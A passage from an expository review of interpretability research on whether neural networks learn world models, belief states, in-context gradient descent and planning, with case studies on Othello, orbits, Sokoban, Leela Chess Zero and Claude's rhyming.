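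Other results in the same paper make this less damaging. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the network trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Learning random labels for whole boards is also an odd task. A network that encodes each square separately would naturally make similar predictions for boards that differ by one disc, and the test counts this as a failure. The test also measures what further training produces, so it can't show which representation the network uses when it plays.

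The same paper reports a clearer failure with planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the strength of gravity and searched for formulas that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

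Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so nothing in the input indicated which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the trained network's embeddings of these symbols explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute the distances it needed to calculate forces.

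They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the training inputs to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how far back attention could reach. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are nearly enough to predict the next one. For a planet orbiting a fixed sun of mass M, and short intervals Δt,

next ≈ 2 · current − previous − GM(Δt)² · current / r³,

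where each position is measured from the sun and G is the gravitational constant. Liu and colleagues report that networks with a long view of the past fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while those with a short view represented the forces.

Their simulated orbits all had the same value of GM, so these networks didn't have to learn how gravity depends on mass. Limiting attention to recent positions also builds in a fact about physics. But the results suggest that the earlier failure came more from one way of presenting the data than from next-step prediction in general. They refine the prediction that a network trained on orbits will learn the laws behind them, since whether it does depends on the input format and on how much of the past it can use.

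### Three claims about a world model

People who say a network has a world model may mean that its activations contain the state, that it uses that state, or that it has learned the rules in a general form.

The claim that the board state can be decoded is *confirmed* for the Othello network trained on random games. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* adds that the sixth layer holds only one linear copy of the board. The researchers trained a probe that reached 99.4% accuracy, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a second probe, which was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. Being able to decode the state shows only a modest amount, however, because probes also worked well on taxi networks that failed the compression test.

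The claim that the Othello network uses the state is also *confirmed*, since editing its internal board changes the moves it predicts, though simpler rules seem to help late in the game. The claim is *untested* for the taxi and orbit networks, because Vafa and colleagues didn't edit those networks' activations.

The claim that the Othello network as a whole has learned the rules as one compact procedure is *overturned*, because the network uses separate neurons for separate lines and a rule for A4 that later layers sometimes have to correct. The network's behaviour also suggests that the claim is wrong. Garg found that its first choice was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% after a pass, which a player must make when they have no legal move. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, but an exact procedure could have inferred them from the board. The weaker claim that most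 of the local rules are copies of a few general templates is *untested*, and the network's near-perfect scores on Vafa and colleagues' coherence tests are compatible with it.

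## Belief states and in-context learning: structures derived before they were looked for

The researchers who examined Othello-GPT's activations expected to find a representation of the board, but they had no theory of how it would be encoded. In two other cases, theorists predicted a structure in enough detail that a trained network could clearly fail to match it. The first concerns networks that predict a process whose state they can't observe. The second concerns in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

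### Tracking a state nobody can see

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols, with probabilities that depend on the state. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer needs the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far.

Suppose state A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2. Both emit "0" the rest of the time, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" can use Bayes' rule to get the probability of A:

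0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The process may then change state, so the probability of A at the next step is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The observer should therefore give another "1" a probability of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64. If a "0" comes instead, updating on it lowers the probability of A to 0.43. Seeing the two symbols in the opposite order, "0" and then "1", gives 0.57, because recent symbols are better evidence about the current state.

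In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a network trained to predict the symbols would represent the belief state, even though it has no access to the states themselves. Two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones, so a network that discards the difference between them will eventually predict worse. A recurrent network has to carry everything it needs from one step to the next, and for such a network it is a theorem that the best possible performance requires keeping that difference. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, and Shai and colleagues describe their prediction for transformers as a hypothesis.

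### A fractal in the activations

Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its favoured symbol with probability 0.85. The belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol shrinks the triangle into a smaller region, and the next symbol shrinks that region again. The points an ideal observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Anyone can calculate this shape from the process without training a network.

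Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 activations at each position in its residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They then used linear regression to look for a map

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of activations, b is the correct belief state, and W and c are fixed numbers. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004 for probabilities between 0 and 1.

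With 64 activations to combine, a regression might produce a desired shape from almost anything. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data, and it worked about as well on the rest. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the inputs. The regression then mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

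Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that its belief states and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities would produce the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues used a second process that separates belief states from next-symbol probabilities. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and then starts again. When an observer knows that the first random bit has just appeared, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variance in the corresponding distances inside the network, while distances between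 next-symbol probabilities explained 31%.

In this network, however, no single layer contained all the belief states. The linear map worked only when Shai and colleagues gave it the activations of all the layers together. The theory hadn't specified a layer, so this result refines the prediction, but it also shows that the researchers had some room to search for layers where the prediction held. The prediction that the representation would be linear could have failed, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

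The earlier experiments didn't test whether the network uses its belief states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extends the finding to recurrent networks. It also reports that networks represent some processes more compactly, using lists of numbers that aren't ordinary probabilities over hidden states.

### The detour through attention

Exact belief updating goes one symbol at a time, because each belief depends on the one before, but attention processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 deal with this difference. They found the expected fractal at the end of the network and a different, unpredicted one between the attention and the neurons.

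Their explanation is that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol and ignores how the symbols bear on each other:

belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol at s) − π],

where π holds the probabilities before any symbols arrive. In the two-state example, a "1" that has just appeared raises the probability of A by 0.24, and each further step into the past multiplies the correction by 0.8. The table compares the exact probability of A with this sum.

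| Symbols so far | Exact | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum is close when the evidence is mixed, but repeated evidence moves it too far, and in the last row it isn't a probability. In the trained networks, the neurons after the attention turn the approximate pattern into the exact one. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully characterise this second step.

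For Mess3, if x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the correction should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x per step. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the attention weights did fall off at that rate. The researchers had noticed this decay before they derived the formula, so the match is only weak evidence for it. But the formula also implies that when x is greater than a third, the factor is negative and the corrections should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head shouldn't be able to produce this pattern. Networks with one head did perform worse on such processes, and networks with two heads learned the predicted pattern, with one head making the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

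The formula matched the intermediate pattern closely when the favoured symbol's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range. Shai and colleagues' original process used a probability of 0.85, which is outside the range.

### Several hidden processes at once

An ideal belief state quickly becomes too large to store. Shai and colleagues note that the belief state for a board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network could avoid this problem by keeping a separate belief about each part of the process.

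Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this by running five independent processes together. They gave each combination of outputs its own symbol, 432 in all, so nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes. A joint belief about all of them needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need two each, 10 in total. Accounting for 95% of the variance in the trained network's activations took 11 dimensions, where the theory predicts 135 for a joint belief and 10 for separate ones.

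They then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. Since an observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, and only when the noise was high enough for the lost information to matter. This is better evidence than most for the claim that training favours simple solutions, because the researchers had defined simplicity beforehand as the number of dimensions. The experiment doesn't show that the network tracks more than next-symbol probabilities, because each separate belief in these processes corresponds to one set of probabilities for that process's next output.

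Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, ran the missing test of whether networks use their belief states. They trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents that respond to each other, then replaced the activations that encode the belief about one agent with those from another sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implies. Such edits didn't work well in networks trained on some other processes.

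Under their theory, hiding one agent's symbols should also make the network's representation larger, even though the network has less to predict, because beliefs about the two agents no longer separate. Exact calculation gives 8 dimensions with both agents visible and about 22 with one hidden. Networks needed more dimensions with an agent hidden in all ten comparisons, as predicted, but the averages were 16 and 27, both higher than calculated.

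### Belief states in language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov processes. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. In each language model's best layer, a linear probe explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states.

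Some of that fit can arise without the full structure of the real sequences. Activations recorded on simpler sequences, where each letter depended on at most the previous one, also gave surprisingly high scores, although the real sequences did better for most processes. The models' predictions were good but not ideal. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a calculation that uses only the last three to five letters.

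The interventions are more informative. When Balcells and colleagues edited the later layers to encode a different belief state, the models' predictions shifted to match it, often about as accurately as the unedited models' predictions matched the original. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. But the part of a belief state that determines the next-letter probabilities may account for the whole shift. Balcells and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

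In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language than letters from an artificial process. He steered a language model in one of eight directions while it wrote, switching every 20 words or so to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A small transformer trained on the resulting text represented the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.49. A control network trained on text that switched between the same directions in no particular order reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current direction, which doesn't require knowing how the directions follow one another.

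The average activations for the eight directions distinguished the two networks better. In the first network, these averages contained a ring, and the true order of the directions fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The ring explained only 38% of the differences between the averages, so it was one pattern among several.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a language model's activations on natural text for triangle-like shapes. The hidden states behind natural text are unknown, so nobody can calculate the correct shape and compare it with the activations. Of 13 candidate groups of features, five passed a test in which position within the shape had to predict the next word better than any single feature could. Only one of the five, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, also steered the model's writing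 well. Levinson calls the results preliminary.

### Learning from examples by gradient descent

In the second case, the prompt contains a small regression problem. It lists examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), followed by a new input x. Each x is a list of numbers, and its y is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the network isn't given.

One could fit those weights by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. Writing w·x for the sum of the products of matching entries, the loss is

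½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient at w = 0 is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η in the opposite direction gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the new input is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention head can compute exactly this. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, then adds up the "values" from those positions, each multiplied by a score for how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1, while linear attention uses the product of key and query directly. With xᵢ as the key, yᵢ as the value and x as the query, a linear head outputs the prediction above, apart from the constant η, which its weights can supply.

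For example, suppose the prompt pairs (1, 0) with 2 and (0, 1) with 3, and the new input is (1, 1). The right answer is 5. With η = 0.5, one step gives a prediction of 0.5 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 1) = 2.5. The next two steps give 3.75 and 4.38. A deeper transformer could carry out one step per layer.

Von Oswald and colleagues set out this construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). They also had to show that training finds suitable weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer can implement many algorithms, and that it isn't obvious training will find the weights for any particular one. Von Oswald and colleagues report "strong evidence that the construction is actually found" when they train multi-layer, attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks. In deeper networks, they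 identify an accelerated version of gradient descent, which they call GD++.

### Where one step is the best a network can do

For a single layer of linear attention, theorists later proved that implementing gradient descent gives the lowest possible training loss, as *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports. A short calculation illustrates how such a result can be exact. Suppose each input has d numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unknown weights come from the same distribution, and the examples contain no errors. The average squared error after one step is then

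d · [1 − 2ηn + η²n(n + d + 1)],

which is smallest when η = 1/(n + d + 1). With 20 examples and 10 numbers per input, the best step size is 1/31, and it leaves an error of about 3.5. Always answering zero would give 10.

One gradient step is the best a very limited layer can do, but it is a poor way to solve the problem. 20 error-free examples are more than enough to work out 10 weights exactly, so an unrestricted method would have an error of 0.

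The match is also less impressive because the layer is so limited. Almost anything useful that one linear head can do here has the form Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·Mx), where M is a table of adjustable numbers that rescales or mixes the entries of x. If M only multiplies by a constant, this is the ordinary gradient step. If M rescales some directions more than others, it is usually a preconditioned step. So almost any trained layer that performed well would have fit the description of a gradient step, ordinary or preconditioned.

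Deeper networks could learn a wider range of algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates* argues that transformers learn a second-order method, one that also uses information about how the gradient changes. If so, the error should fall faster from layer to layer than it would under gradient descent. In the example above, gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, so after four steps a sixteenth is left. A common second-order method, starting from the same first guess, squares the remaining fraction at each step, from a half to a quarter, a sixteenth and then a 256th. If this account is right, gradient descent describes some of the simplest networks but not transformers trained on regression in general.

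*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that transformers that classify examples may use kernel gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that replaces the product xᵢ·x with another measure of similarity.

### The objection from real language models

In these experiments, researchers trained networks directly on regression problems laid out as prompts. Language models train on ordinary text, which looks very different from a list of task examples. According to *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), this makes it unclear where their ability to learn from prompts comes from. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), by Shen and colleagues, questions whether the gradient descent account applies to real language models.

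Because the formula is a sum, a model that took one gradient step on all its examples would give the same answer whatever their order. Language models often give different answers when the examples are reordered. This counts against the simplest version of the account, but not against versions that process the examples one after another, since their results can depend on the order.

A different explanation connects in-context learning to belief states. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning follows from ordinary next-word training. If the training sequences come from many sources, a network predicts better once it has worked out from the context which source produced the current sequence. In the regression problem, the unknown weights are the hidden state, and each example narrows down what they could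 be. The two explanations can both be right, because this one describes what an ideal network should compute and gradient descent is one way to approximate it.

### Whether the network contains an optimiser

If a transformer uses gradient descent to fit a model to the examples in its prompt, then gradient descent has trained a network that runs gradient descent itself. That sounds like Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimiser, which by definition searches using an explicit objective.

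A single linear layer doesn't do this, because it computes one weighted sum without calculating the squared error or comparing alternatives. The error appears only in the researcher's derivation of the formula. A stack of layers that repeatedly improves an estimate is closer to a search, but the objective is still implicit in the form of each update. The mathematical match therefore doesn't settle whether the network has a mesa-objective. Even if the squared error counts as an objective, it measures how well a rule fits the examples in a prompt, which is very different from a goal that an agent pursues in the world.

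### Which prediction took the greater risk

The belief-state prediction was the more specific of the two. For a given process, the theory determines the shape to look for, up to linear changes such as stretching and rotation. A trained network could have held the information in a non-linear form, as the hand-built one did, or used over a hundred dimensions instead of 11. The theory was less specific about which layers would represent the belief states, and it did not cover the intermediate pattern that attention produces.

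The gradient-descent construction is even more detailed because it specifies individual weights, but it covers only linear attention and regression. The architecture almost guarantees a match in one-layer networks. The prediction could more easily have failed in deeper networks, but researchers disagree about which algorithm those networks learned. Counting "accelerated" or "preconditioned" gradient descent as a match makes the account harder to refute, unless someone specifies beforehand which versions count.

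In both cases, attention adds up a separate term for each piece of evidence, though neither prediction started from this. The term is a correction for each symbol in Mess3 and yᵢ(xᵢ·x) for each example in regression. The best possible predictor in both tasks depends on how the pieces of evidence combine, which one such sum can't capture. Researchers therefore couldn't predict the mechanism from the best possible predictor alone, and also had to work out what a single attention layer can compute.

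The belief-state prediction is *confirmed* for small transformers trained on simple hidden processes, because when Ehrlich and colleagues changed the beliefs, the outputs changed to match. Piotrowski and colleagues' result *refines* the prediction by adding the approximate step. Experiments on language models reading artificial sequences give the prediction causal support, but they don't fully separate beliefs from next-symbol probabilities. For ordinary text, it remains largely *untested*. The claim that networks learn to perform gradient descent is *confirmed* for the simplest linear-attention networks and disputed for deeper transformers. It is *untested* as an explanation of how language models learn from prompts, because nobody has traced the proposed updates through the weights of such a model as it works on an ordinary task.

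## Planning in networks trained without a planner

A traditional chess program contains a hand-written planner, which tries out sequences of moves on a model of the board, scores the resulting positions, and plays the first move of the best sequence. A network trained to play well starts without a planner unless its designers build one in, and people have made conflicting predictions about whether training will produce one.

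*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) explored the hypothesis that a network can learn to plan without any special structure for it. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied situations favour search. The rival prediction is that training produces only pattern recognition, through many heuristics that recommend moves from features of the current position. A third prediction is that language models have no reason to work out anything beyond the next word, because training scores them on one word at a time.

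The third prediction has a flaw that is clear even without looking inside a network. Poets often choose the words in the middle of a line to lead up to the rhyme, so predicting the rhyme early can help a model predict those words. Later positions in a transformer also use activations from earlier ones, so training to lower the loss on the last word of a line can change what the network computes at the start of the line. Training could therefore favour planning, though this doesn't show that any trained model plans.

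### What counts as planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to compute. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. But good enough heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the networks.

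*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning agent as one that forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does now.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use "search" to mean something more demanding than planning. A searching agent generates several complete or partial plans, predicts how each would turn out, and selects the one with the highest value. For example, a driver who thinks of one route and changes it after remembering that a bridge on it is closed is planning, while a driver who compares the travel times of five routes is also searching.

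### A Sokoban agent with no planner built in

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible. Guez and colleagues trained networks on four-box levels using model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't give the network a model of what its actions will do.

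Their network, DRC, has a memory shaped like the board. In the version that most later work examined, the network has three layers of 32 channels each, and every channel has one activation per square. Each update computes a square's new activations mainly from the activations of that square and its neighbours. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. The design has no component for proposing or comparing plans, although a board-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid.

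After a billion steps of training, this version solved 99% of new levels. Under the same conditions, the best network with built-in planning machinery solved 84%. With seven boxes instead of four, the agent's success rate fell by only 3.5%. Forcing it to wait a few steps at the start of a level raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. An ordinary recurrent network without the board-shaped memory didn't improve when forced to wait.

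### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on an agent of this kind. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. Another did the same for the agent's own steps onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. The predicted directions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

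They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to those at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

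| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked about a third of the time, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the activations along the short route. The gap is still large in most cases, which is good evidence that the plan influences what the agent does.

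The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and chosen examples don't show how often this happens. They also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, and the plan that the probes decoded became a better predictor of its later moves. This is consistent with the agent improving its plans, but doesn't show how it does so.

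Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 experiments used ordinary difficult levels instead of specially made ones. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing a box's planned direction changed its next move to match in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, provided the push didn't obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's own planned steps succeeded in only 7% and 21% of cases by the same two measures, so the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

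Taufeeque and colleagues also studied why the agent often walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, and the agent's plan improved faster during them than at the same stage of other levels. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced some of the circling with standing still. The circles therefore seem to give the agent time to compute, which would be of little use to a network that only matched patterns in the current position.

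### How a path grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. They didn't need probes, because individual channels encode the plan. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high activation on a square means a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of paths this way.

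Suppose a box is on the first square of a seven-square corridor and the target is on the seventh. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the box activates square 1 in the "right" channel and the target activates square 6. One set of weights extends the path forwards from the box, and another extends it backwards from the target. After one round, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active. After two rounds, all six are active and the two paths have met. Other weights carry a path from one channel to another where it turns a corner.

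Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend paths also spread these negative values along them, so a path that runs into a wall weakens from the blocked end back to the box, and a different route can take its place. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Separate long-term channels, which are outside this competition, store a box's later move across a square that another box has to cross first.

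Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally became inactive within a couple of steps, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights through which they competed. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. The researchers could not label 21 channels. They studied only one network closely, but they found similar parts in four others.

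This is much better evidence of evaluation than a few chosen examples. The network represents where a push would take a box, detects that a wall is in the way, and drops the path as a result. It therefore meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, at least for judging whether a route is possible.

The network selects the shorter of two possible routes because it finishes building that one first. If one route is six squares long and another ten, and paths grow by one square from each end per round, the first is complete after two rounds and the second after four. The shorter route becomes strong first and suppresses the other, without the network measuring either. A route with four extra steps earns 0.4 less reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path activations that corresponds to this difference. They used what they had learned about how routes compete to make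 the agent take the longer of two routes.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, the group concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search, because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. The later work shows partial plans competing, which is closer to search, but the winning plan isn't necessarily the one with the best predicted outcome.

The results for this agent confirm the prediction that planning can arise without a built-in planner and overturn the prediction that training would produce only pattern recognition. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

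### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without the search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

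Leela's developers trained this version on a planner's output, taken from tree searches that an earlier model had run. The case can therefore show that a network can learn to look ahead within a single pass, but not that it would learn to do so from wins and losses alone.

The network has a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can look for where it stores information about a future move. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, information stored on h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece goes there on the first move.

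Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the position, such as an added or missing piece, that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the output of a smaller, weaker version. Such a change should matter mostly for reasons that simple heuristics miss. They then ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position, and measured how much less likely the winning move became.

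In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%. Across the layers, the most important square was first the changed one, then the third move's landing square, and finally the first move's, as one would expect if the network worked back from the later move to the present one.

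One attention head seems to carry out part of that last step. It often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. If the third move brings a rook to a square, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the type of piece that made the third move from carrying information out of that square. In 60% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network works out some consequences of the later move, which is part of evaluating a plan.

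Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given where the first would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

All these figures come from selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker version didn't. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The figures therefore don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

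A sceptic could also say that Leela recognises a familiar pattern of sacrifice and checkmate, since any detector for this pattern would need information from h4. The piece-movement heads make this less likely, because they would let the network work out a move's effects without having seen the whole pattern. But Jenner and colleagues don't know the exact algorithm, and recognising a detailed enough pattern is hard to tell apart from looking two moves ahead. They have good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but not that it searches, because they studied only one line of play at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares several.

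Even where look-ahead works, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors override it. If so, heuristics and look-ahead exist side by side in the same network, and finding the look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to reliably predict the move.

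### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models write one word at a time and can't go back. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a line of verse with a word that both rhymes and makes sense. They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a suitable word at the end.

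Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for them with 30 million features. Each feature is rarely active and often responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The researchers traced which features influenced which others. Because the replacement only approximates the real model, they then tested the results by changing the corresponding activations in Claude.

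In the main example, the first line ends with "grab it", and Claude completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" were active at the end of the first line. They activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. These contributed to the choice of both "rabbit" at the end and "like" several words earlier.

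Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a line that led up to "habit" instead. In another test, the researchers suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, which is strong evidence that Claude chooses candidate endings there.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about falling rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green." Injecting "green" overrode the rhyme with "fall", but the rest of the line still makes sense and leads naturally to the new word.

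Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the replacement model may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they studied, and they chose to present successes. They describe their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, and don't claim to know how common it is.

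The rhyme case clearly meets the condition that plans influence present choices. It meets the condition of forming plans in a limited sense, because Claude represents a line's last word in advance, but not the words leading to it. There is little evidence that Claude evaluates plans. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiments don't show that Claude predicts how good a line each would produce, or how it chooses between them.

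### Rhymes in open models

Later studies distinguish forward planning, which means representing the rhyme before writing the line, from backward planning, which means choosing the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) requires evidence of both and reports it in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It also describes circuits similar to Claude's. Steering with the average difference in activations between two rhymes altered both kinds of planning.

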